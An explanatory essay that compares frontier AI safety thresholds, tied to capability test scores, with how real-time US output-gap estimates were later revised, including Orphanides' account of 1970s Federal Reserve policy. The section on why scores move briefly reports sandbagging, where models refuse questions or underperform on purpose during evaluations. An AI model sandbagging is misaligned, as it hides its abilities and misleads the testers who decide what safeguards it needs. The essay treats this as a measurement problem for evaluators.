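# Making safety threshold decisions from capability measurements that will later be revised

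## Safety thresholds, capability scores and why the scores change later

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Many have published a frontier AI safety framework, which ties a model's protections to its test results. Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

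A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. Nine of these contain capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do.

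Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on safety thresholds, because those who expect such models soon get safeguards soon, and those who expect them late or not at all pay for little beyond the testing. But this arrangement works only as well as the tests do. A developer has to decide using the score it has at the time, and the same model's score often changes later.

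### One commitment, from ability to safeguard

Testers cannot directly measure whether a model can coach a person without specialist training through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, because that would mean asking novices to build one, half of them with the model's help, and comparing the two groups. They use substitutes instead. They might have novices carry out similar laboratory work on a harmless organism, or put questions to the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes a common approach in which experts name a step that stops most novices, such as hands-on laboratory skill, and testers measure whether the model can get people past it.

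As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer tests its models on 200 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and sets the threshold at 60% correct. If a model scores below 60%, the developer releases it as usual. If it scores 60% or more, the developer must meet two requirements, both taken from the Carnegie Endowment primer. It may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse.

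The capability threshold is a level of coaching ability, and the 60% line is the developer's guess at where that level falls on this test. The rule that connects the line to the safeguards is called a trigger, and it requires a stated action once a measured quantity crosses a stated line. Magic, a company that builds coding models, adopted an unusually simple trigger. If a model scores above 50% on a programming test called LiveCodeBench, the company must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. In most of the frameworks that METR compared, numbers matter less, and staff use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has reached a threshold described in words.

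Question-and-answer tests are usually easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably cannot coach a novice through that task, but passing doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, requiring safeguards once tests indicate that a model is near the dangerous level, without waiting for clear proof that it has reached it.

### Ability, score and risk

A model's ability is what it can do, which nobody observes directly. Its score is the result of one test on one occasion. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, compares the problem to measurement in the social sciences, where researchers infer something unobservable from indicators they can record. An indicator is valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure. A model's answers to questions about failed procedures, for example, may be a poor guide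 to how well it would help a real beginner in the lab. An indicator is reliable if it gives consistent results. If one team reports 48% and another 63% for the same model, the test has little reliability.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five things that jointly produce a score: the model, the software that runs the test, the effort spent on drawing out good performance, the sample of tasks, and whether the model has seen the material before. It gives the example of two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by working through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. Identifying which student understands the subject requires information about how the exam was run.

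Risk is a further step away, because it depends on people and circumstances as well as on the model. For the deliberate misuse of AI, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write expected harm as a product:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

They then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. Public access through an online service counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and publishing the weights can count as more, since people can then copy the model and remove its safety training. To use invented figures, a model with the same ability and the same score might enable 10 million dollars of harm a year through a public service, 3 million behind a vetting process, and 20 million as a free download.

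Safety thresholds are meant to limit risk, but they are set on capability, mainly because developers can measure it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats capability as an indirect proxy for risk because reliable risk estimates are hard to produce for a technology with so little accident history. The proxy can miss things, however. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and behaviour in use. In one of its examples, models that developers had tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than counterparts with similar benchmark scores.

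### Three reasons a score moves

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Too little effort produces a score that is too low, and the same model can do better months later when someone finds a better prompt, connects it to a search engine or lets it work longer on each problem. Sometimes the model refused the original questions or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the testers mistook this for inability. Further elicitation mostly raises scores because, apart from chance variation, another attempt can only add to what testers have already seen a model do. OpenAI's framework, in the passage METR reproduces, therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Microsoft's framework provides for repeating its initial tests at least every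 six months to account for improvements in tools and fine-tuning.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, by contrast inflates the score, because the model can recall answers it was supposed to work out. When testers find and remove the affected questions, or write new ones, the score usually falls. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) therefore recommends treating results on public benchmarks, the standard test sets that many groups share, as an upper bound. Keeping the questions secret only partly prevents inflated scores. As Angulo and colleagues point out, a model may have been trained on the published case reports used to write the secret questions, and a model with web access can look up the answers during the test.

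A score can understate a model's capability or overstate it, and a score from a public test with modest elicitation is open to both errors. Such a score is therefore neither a lower bound nor an upper bound on capability. The two errors may partly cancel, but a developer has no grounds for assuming that they do.

The last reason scores change is that the test itself changes. People who write answer keys make mistakes, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes, and the choice of metric can change the results even when the key is right. If 5 answers in a key of 100 are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95, then 100 once the key is corrected. Such corrections tend to raise the scores of strong models, which lost the most marks to the faulty items. Other changes, such as replacing tasks or adopting a new formula for combining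 results, can raise or lower scores, and can affect every model at once.

### Real-time estimates, final estimates and vintages

Economists have precise terms for this that fit AI scores well. In the invented example, suppose the developer tests its model in March, gets 54%, and releases it without the extra safeguards because the score is below 60%. In September, a second team with better tools gets 66% from the same model. The real-time estimate is the value available to the decision-maker on the day of the decision, here 54%. The final estimate is the value computed later for the same model with more data or better methods, here 66%. The revision is the final estimate minus the real-time estimate, here +12 points. A positive revision means the real-time estimate was too low.

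The word "final" is too strong, since a third team could change the score again. A rise in the score that comes from further training is not a revision. If the developer trains the model further in June and releases the result as an update, the update is a new model with its own real-time estimate.

A vintage is a complete set of estimates as it stood on one date or under one version of a test. The March scores for every model the developer had tested form one vintage, and the scores under a corrected question set form another. A safety threshold is also specific to a vintage. If a corrected answer key raises all scores by about eight points, 60% on the new version indicates less ability than 60% on the old one, so a developer who compares new scores with the old threshold unintentionally makes its rule stricter.

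### Missed and false triggers

A revision has consequences for the decision only when it carries the score across the line. Twelve points make no difference to a model that first scored 30. Two points are enough for a model that scored 59. Setting what the score showed against the truth gives four cases:

| | True ability below the capability threshold | True ability at or above the capability threshold |
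|---|---|---|
| **Score below the line, no added safeguards** | Correct inaction | Missed trigger |
| **Score at or above the line, safeguards required** | False trigger | Correct action |

The model in the example looks like a missed trigger because its developer failed to act although the model's true ability was probably above the threshold. We can only say "probably" because the table's columns refer to true ability, which nobody can observe directly. In practice, people classify past decisions by the final estimate and accept that they will misclassify some. Better elicitation raises scores, so it tends to expose missed triggers. Discovering contamination usually lowers them, so it tends to expose false triggers.

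The two errors harm different people in different ways. A false trigger costs the developer money and time, and users lose some legitimate answers because a stricter model refuses to give them. A missed trigger leaves a model that can help build a weapon in use without the matching protections, and if the developer has published the weights, it cannot take them back. Kasirzadeh singles out this second error and argues for mechanisms to hold developers accountable for it. Some companies already lean towards caution. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because further testing might still have shown that the models had crossed a threshold.

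### The output gap and the Taylor rule

Central banks have faced a similar problem for much longer. The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing inflation up. If an economy could produce 100 and produces 96, the gap is −4%, which means workers and factories stand idle and a lower interest rate would help put them to use. A positive gap is a sign of overheating and a reason to raise the rate. Nobody can observe what the economy could produce, and the Congressional Research Service's *Monetary Policy and the Taylor Rule* adds that the figures economists can observe arrive late and change afterwards. Officials must infer the output gap from indicators before they act, as they must with a model's true ability.

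The Taylor rule is a formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 for setting the interest rate. The version in the Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* is, in plain words:

$$\text{interest rate} = \text{neutral rate} + \text{inflation} + 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - 2) + 0.5 \times \text{output gap}$$

The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted rate that would, on average, keep inflation at 2% in an economy running at full capacity. Put it at 2%, with inflation also at 2% and a measured gap of −4%, and the formula gives 2 + 2 + 0 − 2 = 2%. Now suppose later data show that the gap was really zero. The right answer was 4%. The mistake passes through the last term alone:

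$$0.5 \times 4 \text{ points of gap error} = 2 \text{ points of interest-rate error}$$

Central banks usually move rates a quarter of a point at a time, so this error equals eight ordinary steps. Under the Taylor rule, any error in the gap shifts the rate in proportion, whereas an error in a capability score changes whether safeguards apply, but only if it moves the score across the threshold. Federal Reserve officials consult several such formulas and follow none of them mechanically, much as most AI developers combine scores with judgement.

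The economic work is useful here because economists have kept old versions of the data for decades, so they can compare what officials saw at the time with what later data showed. *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (Orphanides, 1998) made this comparison for the Taylor rule. The rule's recommendations based on real-time data differed considerably from those based on revised data, and the recommendations for a given quarter were still changing substantially a year later. AI has no comparable records yet. The first safety framework dates from September 2023, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST inviting comments until March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

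Revisions to the Federal Reserve's output gap have been as large as the gap itself, according to *The Federal Reserve's output gap*. They can be large even after many years, so an economist who judges an old decision against today's "final" figure may have to judge it again if that figure is revised.

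## How far real-time estimates of the US output gap were revised

In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) estimated the US output gap for each quarter from the mid-1960s to 1997 using only the data available at the time, then compared those estimates with what the same methods produced from data available in 2000. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the study in 2002, and most later work on the reliability of output gap estimates builds on it.

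### Eight ways of separating trend from cycle

To estimate an output gap, an economist splits output into a trend, which stands in for what the economy could produce, and a cycle, which is the gap:

$$\log(\text{output}) = \text{trend} + \text{cycle}$$

Economists don't agree on how to make the split, so Orphanides and van Norden tried eight methods. Three fit a fixed shape to the history of output: a straight line, a quadratic curve, and a straight line with a bend at the end of 1973, when US growth slowed. They included the bend only in calculations from 1977 on, because an economist could not reasonably have added it much earlier. A fourth method, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, draws a smooth curve that follows the data gradually.

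The other four are unobserved-components models. These treat the trend and the cycle as hidden processes, usually with their own random shocks, and estimate their behavior from the data. In the Watson model, the trend grows at a constant average rate, while in the Harvey-Clark model that rate can drift. The Kuttner model adds inflation data to the Watson model, and the Gerlach-Smets model adds them to the Harvey-Clark model.

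Orphanides and van Norden ran every method on every quarterly vintage from 1965 to 1997. They built each method's real-time series from its estimates for the newest quarter in each vintage. For the final series, they ran each method once on the 2000 data.

### Four estimates for each quarter

A real-time estimate can be wrong because statisticians later correct the data, because the model's parameters (its estimated settings, such as the average growth rate) change as the sample grows, or because later quarters show what was really going on. To separate these, Orphanides and van Norden calculated two estimates in between. For the first quarter of 1975, for example, the four would be:

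| Estimate | Data used | Parameters estimated from | Uses quarters after early 1975 to place the trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time | As published at the time | Data up to early 1975 | No |
| Quasi-Real | 2000 version | Data up to early 1975 | No |
| Quasi-Final | 2000 version | The whole history | No |
| Final | 2000 version | The whole history | Yes |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the differences between rows add up to the total revision:

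$$\text{Final} - \text{Real-Time} = \underbrace{(\text{Quasi-Real} - \text{Real-Time})}_{\text{corrected data}} + \underbrace{(\text{Quasi-Final} - \text{Quasi-Real})}_{\text{new parameters}} + \underbrace{(\text{Final} - \text{Quasi-Final})}_{\text{hindsight}}$$

In the Watson model, the average revision was 2.53 percentage points, of which corrected data contributed 0.37, new parameters 1.45 and hindsight 0.71. This three-way breakdown exists only for the four unobserved-components models. For the other methods, the calculation separates the effect of corrected data from all other effects combined.

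### The size of the revisions

The table gives results for 1966 to 1997. The root mean square measures the typical size of a revision, with extra weight on large ones, and the standard deviation measures how much the final gap varied.

| Method | Root mean square revision (points) | Standard deviation of final gap (points) | Correlation of real-time with final | Wrong sign | Autocorrelation of revisions |
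|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.12 | 3.87 | 0.89 | 49% | 0.91 |
| Line with a bend | 1.78 | 2.58 | 0.82 | 22% | 0.85 |
| Quadratic curve | 2.91 | 2.72 | 0.58 | 35% | 0.96 |
| Hodrick-Prescott | 1.83 | 1.65 | 0.49 | 41% | 0.93 |
| Watson | 2.78 | 2.37 | 0.89 | 42% | 0.89 |
| Kuttner | 3.97 | 3.63 | 0.88 | 49% | 0.92 |
| Harvey-Clark | 1.82 | 2.17 | 0.77 | 34% | 0.92 |
| Gerlach-Smets | 2.17 | 1.95 | 0.75 | 41% | 0.80 |

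For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical movement in the gap. For five methods, the real-time estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time, showing slack where the final estimate shows overheating, or the reverse. If a central bank had set a trigger at zero, it would have been missed or falsely set off in each of those quarters.

The real-time straight-line estimates were highly correlated with the final ones (0.89), but they had the wrong sign in about half of all quarters because they were on average 4.8 points too low. An economist could still use such a series to judge whether the gap was widening or narrowing. It would be of little use for deciding whether output was above or below potential.

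The last column measures how much of one quarter's error carries over into the next. At 0.9, an error of 2 points shrinks on average to 1.8 points after a quarter and about 1.3 points after a year. Waiting for another reading or two, or averaging over a few quarters, therefore removes little of the error.

Experienced Federal Reserve staff did no better than these mechanical methods, at least in the 1980s and early 1990s. The revisions to their estimates had a root mean square of 2.84 points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.44 for the gap itself, and the autocorrelation of the revisions again exceeded 0.8. The official estimates that the staff relied on in the 1960s and 1970s had even larger errors.

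All of these figures probably understate the error in the real-time estimates. The final estimates contain errors too, so if revisions bring an estimate closer to the truth, the total revision is a lower bound on the real-time error.

### Why the newest quarter is the hardest

Data corrections accounted for the smaller part of most revisions. With the Hodrick-Prescott filter, the root mean square revision was 0.66 points from data corrections and 1.60 from everything else. With a straight-line trend, the figures were 1.44 and 4.34. But in the Gerlach-Smets model, data corrections (2.05) mattered about as much as new parameters (2.09), and they accounted for nearly all of the straight-line revision for late 1995. For the methods as a group, Orphanides and van Norden conclude that better source data would still have left real-time gaps unreliable, because most of the error came from estimating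 the trend at the end of the sample.

For example, suppose an economy has grown 3% a year for a decade but grows only 1% this year. If its potential also grew 3%, output is now about 2% below potential and the central bank has reason to cut interest rates. If potential growth has slowed to 1%, the gap is zero and a cut would be a mistake. This year's figures are the same in both cases, so measuring them more accurately wouldn't distinguish the two. Growth of 5% next year would show that the slow year was a dip, while three more years of 1% growth would show that the trend had changed. Economists can use data from both before and after a quarter in the middle of the sample, but for the newest quarter they have no later data.

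US trend growth slowed over these decades, so the three methods that assume a constant rate (the straight line, Watson and Kuttner) did badly on average. Each new year of slower growth lowered the estimated trend, including potential output for earlier years, so estimates of past gaps kept moving up. At the bottom of the 1975 recession, the straight-line method showed a very deep slump in real time, but the gap was later revised to roughly zero.

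Errors were also larger than usual around business-cycle peaks. In the three quarters centred on each peak, all eight methods underestimated the gap on average, and all but the line with a bend did so by more than 1.5 points. The Hodrick-Prescott filter's average revision was 0.30 points over the whole period and 2.38 at peaks. Near the top of a boom, the latest observations are all high and a flexible trend bends up towards them, so part of the boom is treated as new productive capacity. Data from the recession that follows pull the trend back down. An earlier version of the study, Orphanides and van Norden (1999), *The Reliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, points out that policy mistakes caused by mismeasurement do the most harm at these times.

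### Inflation data and the stated margins of error

The Kuttner and Gerlach-Smets models had larger revisions than their simpler counterparts, even though they also use inflation data: 3.97 points for Kuttner against 2.78 for Watson, and 2.17 for Gerlach-Smets against 1.82 for Harvey-Clark. Both models use the Phillips curve, the relationship in which prices accelerate when the economy overheats. This should help explain a year of slow growth, because falling inflation suggests slack and steady inflation suggests that potential has slowed.

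The problem was that adding inflation also added parameters. The Watson and Harvey-Clark models have five each. Kuttner's version with inflation has eight more and Gerlach and Smets's has six more, and economists have to estimate all of them from the same few decades of data. Assuming the parameters are known, adding inflation helps the Harvey-Clark model somewhat, lowering the average standard error of the gap from 2.32 percentage points to 1.93. Once the calculation allows for uncertainty about the parameters, adding inflation raises the standard error from 2.46 to 8.78.

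Poor estimates do less harm if they come with an accurate margin of error, because a policymaker who knows the gap lies between −4 and +2 can allow for that uncertainty. Orphanides and van Norden checked the margins by comparing the revisions each model implied with the actual revisions. The Watson model implied a typical revision of 1.88 points, but the actual figure was 2.79. Kuttner's model implied 1.32, but the actual figure was 3.98, about three times as large. Both models passed when the test covered only the effect of hindsight. Their margins left out later data corrections and used parameter uncertainty estimated from the full sample, although an economist in 1975 had a much shorter one.

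The Harvey-Clark and Gerlach-Smets margins of error were about right or somewhat too wide, but they included zero in nearly every quarter from 1966 to 1997, so an economist who trusted them could almost never have said whether the economy was above or below potential, even in hindsight. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* also finds misleading margins for the eurozone, and argues that anyone who publishes a gap estimate should also publish a range and later check how often the outcome fell inside it.

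### News and noise

Some revisions can be predicted from the early estimate, while others cannot. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) drew this distinction for gross national product (GNP), then the main measure of US output. An early estimate contains noise if it equals the true value plus a measurement error, as when a survey samples too few firms, and the revision removes that error. If the early estimate is the best possible forecast from the information available at the time, the revision reflects news, meaning information that arrived later.

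A regression of the revision on what people knew at the time can tell them apart:

$$\text{revision} = a + b \times \text{early estimate} + c \times \text{other information known that day} + \text{residual}$$

If revisions are news, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero, because anything that predicted the revision would already have gone into the estimate. If they are noise, $b$ is negative. Unusually high early figures are high partly because their errors happened to be positive, and the correction brings them down. With a measurement error unrelated to the true value,

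$$b = -\frac{\text{variance of the error}}{\text{variance of the true value} + \text{variance of the error}}$$

If the true value has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, $b$ is −0.2, so revisions will on average remove a fifth of any departure from the mean. A second check compares the variance of successive estimates. It rises in later vintages if revisions add news, because a good forecast varies less than the quantity it forecasts, and falls if they remove noise.

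Mankiw and Shapiro found that GNP growth revisions between 1976 and 1982 looked like news. For real growth, the slope on the estimate published 15 days after the quarter was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero, and the standard deviation of growth rose from 3.8 points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the final ones. The sample was under 30 quarters, which makes a modest slope hard to detect. Revisions from the 15-day estimate to the final one were not small, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points at an annual rate. If the first report showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would exceed 2%. Money stock announcements, by contrast, behaved like noise.

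On this test, real-time output gaps are closer to noise. Orphanides and van Norden did not run the regression, but $b$ can be calculated from the correlations and standard deviations they published. It is negative for seven of the eight methods, ranging from about −0.13 for the straight line and Harvey-Clark to −0.57 for the Hodrick-Prescott filter. A real-time Hodrick-Prescott gap of −4% would on average have been revised to about −1.5%. In the Kuttner model $b$ is close to zero, but $a$ is about 3.6 points, so its revisions were nearly always upward and in that sense also predictable. These values come from the whole period up to 1997, so an economist working in 1975 could not have known them.

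If revisions are noise, a decision-maker should move the early number towards its usual level before acting on it. If they are news, the early number is already the best available guess, and the decision-maker can only allow for a wide range around it.

### Did the Federal Reserve get better at it?

For a while, the Federal Reserve staff's real-time estimates seemed to have improved. Edge and Rudd (2012), in *Real-Time Properties of the Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, examined revisions to the staff's estimates from 1996 to 2006. The root mean square revision was 0.71 percentage points, about half the standard deviation of the gap, whereas in the 1980s it had been larger than the standard deviation. A calmer economy doesn't seem to explain the change, because most mechanical methods had revisions at least as large relative to the gap in the later years as before. Edge and Rudd suggest that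 the difference came from the staff's judgement or their practice of pooling several methods. Errors were still persistent, with an autocorrelation of 0.91, partly because the staff took until about 1998 to account for the faster productivity growth of the mid-1990s.

Their "final" estimates dated from December 2006, only months after the last real-time ones. Edge and Rudd dropped the most recent two years as a check and got nearly the same answer, but they also cautioned that the improvement might not survive the financial crisis. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* took the question up again with later vintages:

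| Period of real-time estimates | Vintage treated as final | Root mean square revision (points) | Standard deviation of final gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1992 | November 1994 | 2.79 | 2.47 | 1.13 |
| 1980–1992 | December 2016 | 2.88 | 2.38 | 1.21 |
| 1994–2006 | October 2008 | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.53 |
| 1994–2006 | December 2016 | 1.32 | 1.44 | 0.92 |

The ratio falls by more than half between the two periods when measured against the 2008 vintage, but the fall is much smaller and no longer statistically significant when measured against the 2016 vintage. Most of the difference comes from a revision in March 2012, when the staff lowered their estimate of potential output, which raised the gap for every year back to 2001. They also lowered the gap for 1994 to 2000. The Federal Reserve keeps these staff documents confidential for five years, so outsiders could not have learned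 of the change before 2017.

The staff's estimates did become less biased. They were about 2.2 points too low on average for the 1980s, but for 1994 to 2006 the average error was close to zero whichever vintage one uses. The ratio is lower again for 2007 to 2014, at 0.57, but the latest of those estimates had been open to revision for only two years by the 2016 vintage, and the mechanical methods improved over the same period. The estimates for 1994 to 2006 looked just as good before the crisis, so it seems too soon to credit the staff with the lower ratio.

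### Europe and the rest of the world

Researchers outside the US have mostly found the same thing. Marcellino and Musso (2010), in *The Reliability of Real Time Estimates of the Euro Area Output Gap*, examined estimates by the IMF, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the European Commission and a set of statistical models. They found that both the size and the sign of the real-time gap were very uncertain, mainly because the models' parameters were unstable. The methods also disagreed almost as much after revision. From 1998 to 2006, the highest and lowest estimates were on average 1.6 points apart in real time and 1.5 points apart in their final versions.

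Real-time estimates of the output gap also tend to be revised upward. Barkema, Gudmundsson and Mrkaic (2020), in *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About Output Gaps?*, collected the IMF's estimates for countries around the world from 1995 to 2018. The average gap was −1.02% in real time, −0.69% a year later and 0.11% in the latest vintage. The IMF's economists had regularly estimated slack that later revisions removed. Kangur, Kirabaeva and colleagues (2019), in *How Informative Are Real Time Output Gap Estimates in Europe?*, attribute most of the same bias in Europe to failing to foresee recessions and overestimating what the economy could produce.

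*Output gap uncertainty and real-time monetary policy*, by Grigoli, Herman and colleagues, covers 176 countries and treats the estimate made seven years later as final. About a third of gaps changed sign between the initial and final estimates, from 23% in advanced economies to 39% in low-income ones, and revisions were 30 to 50% larger in downturns. Grigoli and colleagues produced most of these gaps by applying the Hodrick-Prescott filter to IMF data, because many country desks (the IMF teams that follow individual economies) published no gap estimates before 2008. For advanced economies with desk estimates, the desks' revisions were typically larger than the filter's. For the United States, 7 of the desk's 18 initial estimates had changed sign by the final estimate. Grigoli and colleagues could predict only a small share of the variation in revision size from information available at the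 time.

Studies disagree about the source of the error. Barkema and colleagues attribute most of it to potential output, in line with the American results, whereas the OECD working paper *The Usefulness of Output Gaps for Policy Analysis* attributes it mainly to revisions of actual GDP. Slides by the ECB (2023), the euro area's central bank, also give data revisions a significant role. This may be partly because institutions often publish a gap for a year that has not ended, so their revisions include ordinary forecasting errors. More recently, early figures made the recovery from the pandemic look weaker than it turned out to be in both the United States and the euro area, according to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute.

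Newer methods can reduce revisions. Kumar's *The Output Gap* compares eight methods on US data since 1980. It finds that real-time and final estimates agree relatively closely for filters of the type James Hamilton proposed in 2018, which estimate the trend from past data alone. Small revisions don't make an estimate accurate, however, since a method that always reported a gap of zero would never need revising. The average gap still differs by nearly four points from one method to another, so choosing a stable method doesn't establish how large the gap is.

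*Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) applies a similar idea to the trend in inflation. In a standard unobserved-components model, later observations revise the trend even if the parameters are known exactly, because the trend has its own random shocks, which become visible only afterwards. *Deep-$\pi^*$* uses a neural network that calculates each month's trend from data up to that month, so the estimate can change only when the researchers re-estimate the network. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) tests a new model on samples that grow by a quarter at a time. It finds that the model's estimates stay close to the final ones only from 2017 onwards, while those from the older Hodrick-Prescott filter stayed close throughout. The test used today's corrected data for every sample, so its estimates are Quasi-Real and exclude the errors in the figures published at the time.

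## The Federal Reserve in the 1970s: policy set on a mismeasured gap

The official estimates of the US output gap were least accurate in the 1970s, when inflation was also at its worst. Consumer prices rose 3.3% in 1972, 11.0% in 1974 and 13.5% in 1980. *The Great Inflation* (Bryan, 2024) dates the episode from 1965 to 1982, a period that included four recessions and two severe energy shortages. *The Great Inflation of the Seventies* (Nelson, 2004) notes that rival explanations agree on one point, that in retrospect interest rates were too low and a tighter policy would have meant less inflation. Economists disagree about why the Federal Reserve kept rates low. Athanasios Orphanides, who worked there as an economist, argued that it had followed a reasonable policy based on inaccurate data.

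### Rebuilding the figures of the time

Orphanides (2002), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, recalculated the Taylor rule for every quarter from late 1968 to the end of 1979, using only data publicly available at the time. The Council of Economic Advisers had published official estimates of potential output since 1962. Until the end of 1976, a Commerce Department monthly printed them alongside actual output, so old issues show the output gap as estimated at the time. For 1977 to 1979, Orphanides combined the Council's annual figures with the first published estimates of output. Output estimates came out a quarter late, so the rule for the third quarter of 1975 uses the second quarter's gap. The final estimates use data as of October 1999.

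The real-time estimate of the output gap was about two points too low in 1969 and more than ten points too low by 1975. The Council first put output in the second quarter of 1975 about 15% below potential. In January 1977 it cut that shortfall to 10%, and by 1979 the figure was close to 8%. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at 5%.

### Why the error lasted

At the start of the decade the Council assumed that potential output was growing 4.3% a year, close to the 4.2% a year that output had grown from 1950 to 1969. But productivity growth had already begun to slow, and from 1970 to 1998 output grew only 2.8% a year. An economist who assumes 4.3% when potential grows 2.8% overestimates slack by another 1.5 percentage points each year, which adds up to 6 points after four years. The Council lowered its growth figure to 4% in 1974, 3.75% in 1976, 3.5% in 1977 and 3% in 1979,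 always behind the slowdown that later data show.

The Council also took 4% as the natural rate of unemployment, the rate below which inflation starts to accelerate. Later estimates put it at about 6%. Economists at the time used Okun's law, a rule of thumb linking unemployment to output, to count each point of unemployment above the natural rate as about three points of output gap. The two-point error in the natural rate therefore made the estimate of potential output about six points too high.

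The output figures were also wrong. Early data made the recessions of 1970 and 1974 look deeper than they were, which may account for up to five percentage points of the 1975 error in the output gap.

Comparing methods would not have exposed the problem. Peter Clark, who worked on the 1977 revision, noted that researchers between 1964 and 1974 had used several techniques and reached nearly the same estimates, some even higher than the Council's. The first serious warning came in 1973, when inflation accelerated although the official figures showed plenty of slack. The Council lowered its estimates in January 1974, but by then the energy crisis had brought on a recession, and for two years nobody could easily tell a deep slump from a slower trend.

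### The rule with old and new figures

With the real-time figures, the Taylor rule gives interest rates close to those the Federal Reserve set, including the cuts in both recessions and the increases that followed. With the final figures, the gap term alone raises the rule's rate by 1 to more than 5 percentage points. John Taylor had earlier run his rule on revised data and concluded that it would have steered policy away from inflation. Orphanides replied that this was true only for a central bank that had the revised data.

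Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, give figures for two dated quarters. In the first quarter of 1972 the official real-time gap was −6.7% and the revised figure for the same output is −1.3%. Since the rule moves the rate by half of any change in the gap, the revision of 5.4 points raises the recommended rate by 2.7 points. In the third quarter of 1975 the two gaps were −16.2% and −5.0%, which makes a difference of 5.6 points. (The −16.2% is the Council's 15% shortfall expressed in logarithms.)

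A rough calculation shows what this meant for the level of rates. Consumer prices rose 9.1% in 1975, so the rule gives:

$$2 + 9.1 + 0.5 \times (9.1 - 2) + 0.5 \times \text{gap} = 14.65 + 0.5 \times \text{gap}$$

That comes to about 6.6% with the real-time gap and 12.2% with the revised one. The federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers, averaged 5.8% that year. Orphanides used a broader price index and quarterly data, so his figures differ somewhat.

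A lasting error in the gap produces lasting inflation. Suppose the economy is at capacity but the central bank sees 6% slack. The rule then sets the rate too low and inflation climbs. It stops climbing only when the inflation term in the rule has grown enough to cancel the false gap:

$$0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - 2) + 0.5 \times (-6) = 0$$

Inflation settles at 8%, although the central bank is aiming for 2% and following its rule exactly.

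Orphanides (2000), in *The quest for prosperity without inflation*, extended the real-time data to cover 1965 to 1993 and used them to simulate an estimated model of the economy. The paper, which appeared in a journal in 2003, names misperceptions of productive capacity as the primary cause of the inflation of the 1970s. This is a stronger claim than the match between the rule and actual rates, and it depends on four steps:

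1. Policymakers set interest rates using these estimates of the gap, or others like them.
2. The estimates were badly wrong.
3. The policy would have kept inflation low if the estimates had been right.
4. Mismeasurement therefore explains much of the inflation.

### Which gap policymakers believed

Federal Reserve records show that officials reasoned from the output gap. In August 1970 the committee that sets interest rates was evenly split over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued that even the recovery the staff expected would leave output 5.5 to 6% below potential by the second quarter of 1971, which was "not satisfactory as a goal of policy". The committee eased. In May 1975 the staff advised that there was so much slack that a considerably faster expansion would hardly affect inflation. The committee did not ease further, but inflation was still higher than the staff had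 forecast.

These records don't establish that officials used the Council's numbers. In 2000, Taylor argued that the White House had politicised the series and that serious analysts ignored it, including Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978. Nelson finds the charge of politicisation hard to believe, because a government gains nothing by exaggerating how far the economy has fallen short of its potential. In a 1976 debate, Jimmy Carter attacked President Ford by citing a gap of −27%, larger than any official figure. Private forecasters' estimates were also close to the Council's. Otto Eckstein of Data Resources estimated that output in the spring of 1975 was 14.5% below its full-employment path.

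Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell accept that historians should use real-time data but think Orphanides chose the wrong series. They argue that by 1975, published estimates of the natural rate of unemployment were about 5.5%, well above the Council's 4%. Unemployment had peaked at 8.9%, so Okun's law gives a gap of −3 × (8.9 − 5.5) = −10.2%. The last column below shows the result of the rough calculation above for each of their 1975 gaps.

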